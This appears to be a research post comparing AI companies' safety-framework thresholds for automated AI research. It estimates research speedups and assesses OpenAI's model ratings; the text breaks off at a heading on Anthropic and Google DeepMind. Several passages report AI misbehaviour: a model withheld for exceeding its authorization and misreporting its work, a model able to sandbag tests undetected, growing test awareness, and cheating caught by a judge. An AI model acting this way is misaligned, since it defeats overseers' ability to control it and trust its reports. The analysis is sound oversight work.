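Version 2.0 also specified that the people in the comparison had AI tools. Suppose that ten researchers with such tools could do the work of thirty without them. A fully automated system would have had to compete on cost with the ten researchers and their tools, rather than with thirty researchers. Better tools would therefore have made the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.0 dropped this detail, but the effect may be similar, since a real team at Google already uses AI.

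The switch from "the AI R&D pipeline" to "any team" made the wording ambiguous. It could mean that the AI must be able to replace every team, or that replacing one is enough, even a small group working on training data. The first reading fits the rest of the framework much better. Google DeepMind says that a model at this level could quickly give its user capabilities far beyond those at the framework's other levels, which would be a strange claim about a model that could replace only one specialized team.

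Even on the first reading, the new wording may be slightly narrower than the old. A pipeline includes decisions about how to divide computing power among teams and which projects to combine in the next model. An AI could do each team's work and still leave those decisions to managers.

Version 3.0 also moved the two levels into a separate section. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 had treated AI research mainly as a form of misuse, in which someone might take a model and use it to build dangerous AI. Version 3.0 added the concerns that a model with these skills might be better at undermining human control and that companies would have strong reasons to use it widely.

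Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that a model at these levels might act in ways nobody directed and that developers would probably build it into their own AI work. This is why version 3.0 extended the safety case requirement to large-scale use inside Google. Version 2.0 had required safety cases only before general release. Version 3.1 replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk", so a small project can now require a safety case if the model's work is sensitive enough.

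Version 3.1 also put AI research and misalignment into a single risk category. The GovAI reviewer presumes the company did so because the two involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. The category includes a lower level for models that might evade oversight, which is based on stealth and situational awareness rather than research skill.

### Would an "Exceptional AGI" have to cross either level?

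Shah and colleagues use a different milestone in their safety research at Google DeepMind, "Exceptional AGI", which at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The level comes from *Position* (2023), in which Morris and colleagues grade AI by performance and generality and call this level "Virtuoso". It sits between "Expert", which starts at the 90th percentile, and "Superhuman", which means better than everyone.

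An Exceptional AGI would not have to cross either threshold.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level is the clearer case because it depends on a system's deployment. One principle behind the grading scale is to focus on potential instead, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. An Exceptional AGI that had just finished training would not have accelerated anything yet. If it was good at machine-learning research, it would probably reach the acceleration level some time after Google began using it widely, unless a shortage of computing power held back progress.

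The automation level is closer to Exceptional AGI because it also concerns ability, but the two differ in several ways. An Exceptional AGI must excel at a wide range of tasks, which might not include machine-learning research. This difference may be small in practice, because the definition includes learning new skills, and an AI that learned as well as the best 1% of adults could probably become a capable researcher.

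A harder problem is that the 99th percentile may be too low for the automation level, which requires the AI to do the work of any team, including the strongest. If 50,000 people in the world have the skills for advanced machine-learning research, an AI at the 99th percentile would be about as good as the 500th best, and Google may employ some of the people ranked higher. Running many copies quickly might make up for the difference, but probably not on a project that depended on an idea only a few people would have.

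The definition of Exceptional AGI also has no limit on cost. A system that cost twenty times as much as a research team could meet the definition without being an affordable replacement for the team.

An AI could replace every team at Google that works on AI capabilities and still be mediocre at law, medicine and finance. It might not be an Exceptional AGI, depending on how wide a range of tasks the definition requires.

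These differences are less of a problem because Shah and colleagues' plan covers more than Exceptional AGI, which they chose as a concrete illustration. They write that no single capability level marks where severe risks begin, because different harms depend on different capabilities. They intend their methods to work on AI somewhat beyond human ability, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later research.

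They also expect that, for the foreseeable future, AI that improves AI will do the same kinds of research as people do rather than edit its own weights directly. They consider it plausible that this could start a feedback loop, with each improvement helping to produce the next. Progress would accelerate if, for example, making AI software 10% better raised the output of AI-run research by more than 10%, and would slow if it raised output by less.

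Version 1.0 of the framework mentioned "hyperbolic growth" as an extreme case that full automation might make possible. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second six, the third three and so on, capabilities would in theory grow without limit within two years. Physical limits would stop real growth before then, but developers might have very little time to respond.

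Shah and colleagues conclude that safety measures should be ready to apply at short notice. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is a poor signal for when to prepare them, because it is reached only after a speedup has happened. A research team that waited for the company to announce that it had reached the level might start preparing after the period it wanted to prepare for had begun.

Google DeepMind's researchers also differ from OpenAI, whose approach, published in 2022, focused on automating alignment research. They want to automate this research where possible, but as a way to speed it up rather than as the main goal. In the near term, they expect AI to help with tasks common to safety and capability research, such as running experiments and creating datasets. If they are right, both kinds of research would speed up at similar rates, so a model that had become very useful to safety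 researchers would probably have accelerated AI progress too.

They think it is hard to predict whether this will remain true, and Google DeepMind's automation level would not show a difference because it refers only to teams that improve AI capabilities. An AI that could replace every alignment researcher at Google, but none of the company's capability teams, would not reach that level.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

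METR's December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks includes all four of these companies. Meta has since published a new framework.

Amazon's 2025 framework came closest to Google DeepMind's automation level. It set a critical threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that would pose severe risks. Amazon's examples of these risks were faster development of biological and similar weapons and of cyberattack methods. The threshold had no cost condition, so even a very expensive system could have qualified. The framework had no counterpart to Google DeepMind's acceleration level, so it did not cover AI that made researchers many times faster but still needed them.

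Microsoft's 2025 framework had a category called "advanced autonomy", which covered the ability to complete expert-level tasks, such as AI research, without human help. Microsoft rated models in each category from low to critical. A model could have received a high rating for autonomy without being good at AI research. A safety researcher would have needed to see the tests behind the rating to know whether the model could run experiments or was only skilled at other long tasks.

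Meta instead starts from the disasters it wants to prevent. In its earlier framework, it set thresholds according to how far a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. It committed to stopping development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta still focuses on outcomes in its newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control.

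Meta's framework has no separate area for automated AI research. It would fit most naturally under loss of control, because AI that rapidly improved itself could become hard to control. Loss of control is a new area, which Meta presents as part of a broader and more rigorous set of evaluations. Under an approach based on outcomes, faster research would matter because it made a catastrophe more likely, so a large speedup that people kept under control might not count.

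xAI's 2025 framework had no threshold for automated AI research. It covered malicious use and loss of control, and for loss of control it relied largely on measures of how a model behaves, such as how often it lies. These are useful things to know about an AI that does research, but they don't show how much research it can do. An honest model could have automated most of xAI's research without crossing any line in that framework.

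## How much research speed-up would cross each line?

Anthropic's line for acceleration is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. Ryan Greenblatt roughly calculated in 2024 that to double progress, AI would have to help a developer's staff as much as if they worked about four times faster. Reaching OpenAI's line would take help equivalent to working about 14 times faster. Under another assumption he also thought reasonable, the figures are 12 and 121 times.

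### From research labor to AI progress

Greenblatt's calculation, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, starts with the labor multiplier, L. A company with a multiplier of 3 gets two extra units of work for every unit its staff would have done without AI. Some of this extra work is wasted, because researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. If t is the wasted share, the pace of software progress, S, is:

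S = 1 + (L − 1) × (1 − t)

Software here means everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power, such as algorithms, training methods and data. Greenblatt assumed that software accounted for two fifths of AI progress. He left the other three fifths at its normal pace because hardware research takes longer to pay off. The overall rate of progress, P, is then:

P = 0.6 + 0.4 × S

Greenblatt guessed that a quarter of the extra labor from a 3x AI would be wasted. That gives S = 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 and P = 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6, so tripling research labor would make AI progress 1.6 times as fast. He estimated that a 10x AI would make progress 3.2 times as fast, which implies that about 39% of the extra labor would be wasted. He expected a larger share of each additional unit of labor to be wasted as the total grew.

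Solving the same formula in reverse shows that progress doubles when S reaches 3.5 and becomes five times as fast when S reaches 11. The table shows the labor multiplier needed for each speed-up.

| Assumption about computing power | To double progress (Anthropic) | To make progress five times as fast (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| No labor wasted | 3.5 | 11 |
| 25% of extra labor wasted | 4.3 | 14 |
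| Waste grows with labor, at the rate Greenblatt's two estimates imply | 4.8 | 18 or more |
| 50% of extra labor wasted | 6 | 21 |
| Software progress is the square root of labor (S = √L) | 12 | 121 |

In the first four rows, Anthropic's line falls between a 3x AI and a 10x AI. A 10x AI would not reach OpenAI's line even if no labor were wasted, because progress would be only 4.6 times as fast.

The last row uses an alternative that Greenblatt mentioned in passing and called "a reasonable starting guess". Taking the square root treats labor and computing power as equally important to research, so a company that quadruples its labor without buying more computers only doubles its software progress. A 3x AI would then speed up progress by 1.3 times, instead of 1.6 under his main estimate, and a 10x AI would fall just short of doubling it, at about 1.9. Two people who agree that a system is a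 10x AI could therefore disagree about whether it crosses Anthropic's line.

If Google DeepMind's "substantially faster" still means about twice as fast, as it did in its early 2025 example, the multipliers for its acceleration level are the same as Anthropic's.

### Newer evidence about the assumptions

Greenblatt's figure of two fifths for software may be too low. Anthropic estimated in its 2025 policy that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms had added a further 2.8-fold yearly gain. Because these gains multiply, they are best compared by counting doublings. Computing power doubled about 2.1 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about 1.5 times, so software's share was 42%, close to Greenblatt's figure. But Anthropic also estimated a threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training run. Counting these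 improvements as software raises its share to 60%.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) supports a figure in between. Based on several estimates for language models, it puts the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months. At that rate, efficiency gains would account for about half of all progress if computing power grows as Anthropic estimated. It adds that new abilities may have mattered even more than efficiency, though they are harder to measure.

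If a quarter of extra labor is wasted, raising software's share to 60% lowers the multiplier needed to double progress from 4.3 to 3.2, and the multiplier needed for a fivefold speedup from 14 to 10. Under the square-root assumption, the same change lowers them from 12 to 7 and from 121 to 59. The software share therefore matters, but less than the assumption about computing power.

That assumption is harder to check. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work among the factors that could dampen a speedup. Forethought describes an opposing effect, in which better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments.

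OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports a survey of the company's researchers on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If computing power and labor were equally important, as the square root implies, the two percentages should be about the same. The researchers were less willing to give up computing power, which suggests a bottleneck at least as severe as the square root implies. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they fit the table's last row better than the other rows.

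### Faster than what?

A speedup also has to be measured against a baseline, and a condition that AI could replace research staff has to specify how much the AI may cost. Greenblatt and the three main developers made different choices about the baseline and the cost limit.

| Source | Speedup | Baseline | Limit on the cost of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's labels | 3 or 10 times the research labor | The same staff with only the AI that was public in January 2023 | Equal to total salaries |
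| Anthropic | Twice the rate of progress | The faster of two rates: the one expected without significant AI help, and the fastest extended one seen without it | Five times the cost of the staff, for replacement only |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times the rate of progress | 2024 | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster progress | Historical rates | Roughly the cost of the staff, for replacement only |

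"Double the rate" is easy to misread when progress compounds, because it means squaring the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain would equal only 1.3 normal years of progress. If OpenAI's fivefold pace lasted a full year, with the same ninefold gain in a normal year, the total gain would be 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold.

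Greenblatt's P makes a counterfactual comparison between a company's progress with AI and what the same company would have achieved without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare current progress with past progress. Anthropic requires progress to double on both comparisons, and clarified in its July 2026 revision that a large counterfactual effect alone is not enough.

Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate, perhaps because researchers had already found the easiest improvements. If AI triples that slower rate, the actual rate is 1.5 times the old one. The table compares this case with three others. It assumes that the old rate is the fastest Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

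| Rate without AI | What AI does | Actual rate | Enough for Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old rate | Triples it | 1.5 times the old rate | No |
| Half the old rate | Quadruples it | Twice the old rate | Yes |
| Same as the old rate | Doubles it | Twice the old rate | Yes |
| 1.5 times the old rate, thanks to more chips | Adds a third | Twice the old rate | No |

Anthropic explains that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, progress will probably stay steady rather than run away. This rule works well for detecting runaway progress but poorly for detecting dependence on AI. In the first case, two thirds of the company's progress would disappear without AI, and its staff would already face most of the problems of supervising AI researchers.

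The rule can also raise the labor multiplier a company needs. If progress would otherwise have halved, AI has to quadruple it rather than double it. With a quarter of the extra labor wasted, quadrupling progress takes a multiplier of 11, compared with 4.3 for doubling it.

The measured speed-up also depends on which years a company uses as its baseline. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated in 2024, at about the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautions that the acceleration may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A company that compared its progress with the years before 2024 would find a larger speed-up than one that used later years. If AI contributed little to the acceleration and the faster pace lasted for three generations of models, Anthropic would have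 to use the faster pace as its baseline. Google DeepMind's "historical rates" would allow either baseline.

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2024, but it includes any help AI was already giving that year. If that help sped up progress by 10%, a fivefold speedup over 2024 would be 5.5 times the rate without AI, and the labor multiplier needed would rise from 14 to 16.

A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen can also meet its test. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this avoids waiting for benchmark scores to confirm a speedup. But outsiders then have to trust the company's forecast.

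### What may the AI cost?

An AI that could do all of a company's research at four times the cost of its staff would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's.

Like an expensive TEDAI, it might hardly speed up research. If AI spending were capped at the payroll, as in Greenblatt's definition, the AI's labor multiplier would be 1.25 and progress would be about 8% faster. To reach a multiplier of 4.3, the company would have to spend 13 times its payroll on the AI. Anthropic sets no spending limit for acceleration, so a company that could afford this could also cross the line that way.

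The gap between the two cost conditions may not last long. Forethought cites an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. At that rate, an AI that starts out costing four times as much as the staff would cost the same as them in about seven months. If costs halve every six months, it would take a year. A safety team could treat an AI meeting Anthropic's replacement condition as an early warning for Google DeepMind's condition, though it would give them little notice.

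Some companies may already exceed Greenblatt's spending limit. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, at the prices it charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to $600,000 and $5.75 million. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, but it probably still spends more on AI for its heaviest users than on their salaries. A speedup measured at this level of spending could overstate the labor multiplier as Greenblatt defined it.

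### Can task length stand in for speedup?

Measuring a labor multiplier requires knowing what a company would have done without AI. The length of task that a model can complete is much easier to measure, which makes it a tempting substitute. Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would correspond to four-hour tasks and a 10x AI to two-day tasks, and put three question marks after each guess.

By this guide, public models are already past the 10x level of two working days, or 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

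But Greenblatt was using a different scale, called t-AGI. An AI counts as a four-hour AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts have four hours for each. METR's time horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time, on mostly software tasks. An AI could have a 27-hour time horizon and still do worse than experts at many shorter tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

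The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest.

OpenAI's figures for real research work are far lower. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This implies that they succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours, which is shorter than Greenblatt's guess for a 3x AI. OpenAI's figures would therefore suggest less than a 3x AI, while METR's tasks would suggest more than a 10x AI.

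Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people should trust the real-world figures. He notes that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, and that between June and October the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's data predicted. He is right that real research tasks are better evidence about research. However, progress on those tasks was not slow, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

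An agent's success rate without human help is also a poor measure of its labor multiplier. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A researcher can still save time on both by handing over the monitoring and working closely with an agent on the code. Greenblatt imagined a 3x AI working partly in this way.

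### How fast is progress now?

The best public estimate of an actual speedup is the rough doubling at Anthropic reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

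Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warnings that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks, or might look larger than it was because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they need adjusting to give the counterfactual P in Greenblatt's formula. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On this simple reading, AI would not have doubled the rate of progress. At the top of METR's range, where progress is three times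 as fast as before, the same calculation gives 2.1, so the estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI has doubled the rate.

A speedup of 1.7 corresponds to a labor multiplier of about 3 if a quarter of the extra labor is wasted, and about 7 under the square-root assumption. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model put the multiplier higher, rating themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

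If 12 were the true multiplier for the whole company, Greenblatt's formula with 25% waste would give progress 4.3 times as fast, which is above METR's range. The square root gives almost exactly 2. This could mean that computing power is a severe bottleneck, but the employees may be overestimating. They answered informal polls, and those with access to the best model may not be typical. Some may also have counted work they would never have done without AI, and Greenblatt excludes such work.

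METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Progress could still scale with the square root of labor, in which case it would keep rising as labor increased, but much more slowly.

OpenAI's survey implies a much smaller multiplier. A researcher who would give up 40% of the team to keep its agents believes that the remaining 60%, with agents, would achieve as much as the whole team without them. That is a multiplier of about 1.7 (1/0.6), which would make progress only 1.2 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula with 25% waste. The true figure could be higher, because the question covered only OpenAI's best coding agents and not every AI tool since January 2023.

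OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for every human workday, a figure also reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the multiplier would be 4.1 and OpenAI's progress would have nearly doubled. However, the survey suggests that an agent's day is worth closer to a fifth of a person's.

Greenblatt expected less than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, he had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 under his 2024 formula. Even METR's highest figure is well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

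## Has any model been judged to cross a line?

At least one model has crossed a developer's threshold for AI research. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had deployed outside the company to reach that level. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used different thresholds and concluded that models they assessed earlier that year had not crossed them. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. In October, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had not significantly accelerated the company's AI R&D.

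All three companies judged their own models. OpenAI has published enough about how its researchers use AI that outsiders can compare its rating with its definition of High.

### OpenAI's ratings since July

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, from the flagship Sol to the fast and cheap Luna. OpenAI rated all three High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but none High for self-improvement. Eight weeks later, OpenAI raised only the cybersecurity rating in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

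| Model | Date of system card | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Critical | High | High |

OpenAI's most capable model spent 11 weeks at the top level for hacking while still below the first threshold for AI research.

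A general capability score is also a poor guide to the rating, as the example of the two GPT-6.2 models shows. OpenAI keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra have very similar scores on this index, although they differ substantially on several other tests and fall on opposite sides of the High threshold.

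OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first High model it has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done. Both problems are reasons to worry about a model that does research, whatever its capability rating.

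### What the self-improvement tests measure

OpenAI introduced its current tests with GPT-5.6. It dropped one older test because models had nearly mastered it, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions.

The test closest to OpenAI's daily work uses 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41). OpenAI reports that this was below its "indicative threshold" for High but does not explain how it chose the threshold. It is more open about biology. For example, it set the threshold for a test on correcting laboratory protocols at 54% because that was the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs. Without a similar explanation for the debugging test, it is hard to see why any particular score should mean that a model is as useful as giving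 every researcher a mid-career engineer.

The debugging test also includes the only tasks in the suite that directly concern alignment. In six of them, a model has to rediscover, without hints, misbehavior or faulty training setups that OpenAI found in real experiments. These six are a small part of the evidence, but a safety researcher would learn more from a separate score on them than from the overall result.

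Of the other four tests, one involves speeding up a program for OpenAI's own chips, and three involve training models:

- In NanoGPT, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the share of the baseline training time that it eliminates. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, a model has five hours and one chip to improve a small open model. It scores 1 if it matches the version that the open model's developer trained to follow instructions, and 0 if it makes no improvement or if an AI judge catches it cheating.
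- In MLE-Bench Revised, a model tackles 72 machine-learning competition problems. It can submit up to three times and see its score each time, and OpenAI ranks its solutions against a set of strong reference solutions.

OpenAI acknowledges that success at NanoGPT does not show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier model. PostTrainBench Lite has much the same limitation, because its experiments are quick and use little compute.

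Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra's NanoGPT score a huge jump and a sign of how quickly AI can go from barely helpful to very helpful at a task. He does not think the five tests give a good picture by themselves, but considers them good enough when OpenAI combines them with what its staff have learned from using the model.

A low score is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high one, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, since better tools or more time might bring out more ability. It also found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI does not report that GPT-6 Astra did this on the self-improvement tests, but the High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra is still more reliable than the "below High" ratings for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2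 Sol. Testing may also get harder, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested.

### Stronger evidence for hacking than for research

OpenAI's case for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity shows what better evidence could look like. OpenAI had retired two hacking benchmarks because they had become too easy. It tested Astra on newer benchmarks and also had it attack real, widely used software. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts realized that this build lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, Astra had adapted the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take over a hardened operating system.

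In separate tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI published this result even though it does not fit well with the company's own.

The self-improvement part of the card has neither kind of evidence. In an equivalent trial, a model would get an open research question and a fixed amount of computing power, and experts would watch for several weeks without helping. This would be expensive, and the experts might disagree about whether the results were good. But it would test the choices that a five-hour exercise leaves out, and an outside group could judge the results without seeing how productive OpenAI's own staff are.

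### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6, three days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

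OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements but did not say what result would have counted as failure. Fortune (2026) called the account unusually granular and noted that it appeared under the company's name, without named authors. Most of the figures measure how much researchers use AI, and they had already grown a great deal by OpenAI's November update.

| Measure | September report (mid-August) | November report (October) |
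|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily AI use, at customer prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th-percentile researcher's daily AI use | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Time that agents spend working | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day |

The last row mixes two units. The October figure comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which also reports that it was 11 times the May figure. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 8 per working day. On that basis, agent time more than doubled in two months.

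An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* mentions a 124-fold rise since December in the output of a typical research employee. That number makes sense only as a count of what agents generated. OpenAI warns that such figures are easy to gather and hard to interpret. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

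Some of the less impressive-sounding evidence is more convincing because it comes from what researchers did rather than what they told a survey. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those requests. Researchers presumably asked colleagues for help less often because agents were good enough, though this evidence covers only troubleshooting.

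Success rates are the most direct evidence about the intern, and they are mixed. Over the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By October, agents could finish 35% of such tasks alone. OpenAI's headline figures do not cover tasks of "a few days", which its definition includes. The definition requires only that the system can do some of these tasks under human direction, so a system could meet it while failing often and needing a lot of help.

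An AI classifier labels each task as a success or failure, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with unclear outcomes. If agents fail more often on tasks whose results are hard to judge, the published success rates are too high. The mix of tasks also changes. Researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate, but they may also learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which raises it.

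### Is the intern High?

By OpenAI's own ratings, the intern was probably below High when the company announced it. OpenAI had just rated GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model, below High. The company did not say which model the intern runs on, so it might be a stronger internal one. But if the intern was GPT-6 Astra with the right tools, OpenAI considered a system below High capable enough to be an intern.

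A system can qualify as an "intern" without reaching High, because "intern" describes the kind of task a system can do, while High describes how much it helps the whole company. For example, a system that needs a researcher to spend the morning writing precise instructions and the afternoon correcting its mistakes counts as an intern, but it doesn't give that researcher the help of a very good mid-career engineer.

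Researchers' use of AI was also uneven. In August, the 90th-percentile researcher used nearly 12 times as much as the median one. The High threshold is meant to be equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant, so meeting it would have required very large gains among the heaviest users to make up for colleagues who gained little.

The best evidence came in November, from an internal poll reported by Infobae. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. OpenAI's definition uses almost the same comparison, including the 2024 baseline. If the 28 were a random sample, the share of all researchers who agree would very likely be above 80%.

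However, people might choose the AI because the AI works at night and doesn't need meetings, even if the engineer would get more done. The researchers who answered may also have been AI enthusiasts, and the newest internal model may have been better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's other survey, which asked researchers how much headcount they would give up to keep the agents, provides a rough check. The median answer of 40% implies that the agents would add about two thirds of an average colleague's output for each remaining researcher. A very good engineer working full time for each researcher would presumably add between half and all of an average colleague's output. By this estimate, the agents are close to the High threshold, but the survey cannot show which side they are on. The researchers may also have been comparing the agents with tools better than those of 2024, in which case the gain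 over the 2024 baseline would be larger.

Overall, the evidence supports OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as High. September's "intern" looks like a slightly weaker system that fell just short of the High threshold. The median researcher's use of AI quadrupled between mid-August and October, and agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. OpenAI therefore plausibly passed the threshold during the autumn, though nobody outside the company could have dated this more precisely.

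OpenAI rates individual models, but its researchers get help from all the models and tools they have. Some of its restrictions from August show how easily work can move between models. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because early signs suggested it might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that in the following week, its researchers used 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models and 17.2% more on other models. The increase offset about 85% of the drop. If stricter rules for High models slowed work with GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers could similarly turn to GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores only slightly lower on OpenAI's general index and is not rated High for self-improvement.

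### How far is OpenAI from Critical?

The Critical threshold requires full automation of AI R&D, and OpenAI's agents are still much too uneven for that. A company that replaced its staff with agents would be held back by the tasks they do worst. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI reports 35% for launching training runs.

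People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked researchers who had worked on its recent models where the main ideas came from. Those who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the long first stage of training, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

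These are recollections, and people may give themselves too much credit. But they fit the researchers' other complaint, that agents lack research taste and produce work that needs close checking before anyone relies on it at scale. Such agents fall far short of "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI treats as an early sign of its Critical threshold. Still, the change between two models released 11 weeks apart is notable, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

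OpenAI's other sign of Critical is progress five times as fast as in 2024. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The first figure is about 17% higher, which may be partly because the versions of the index or the periods differ. Five times Epoch's rate would be 70 points a year. Even if the index misses a good deal of real progress, it is hard to believe that it misses enough to make up the difference.

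A model could be rated High even if the index shows only a modest trend. The High rating concerns how much a model helps researchers, and much of that help may go into work that takes months to reach a released model, or may be lost while experiments wait for computing power.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

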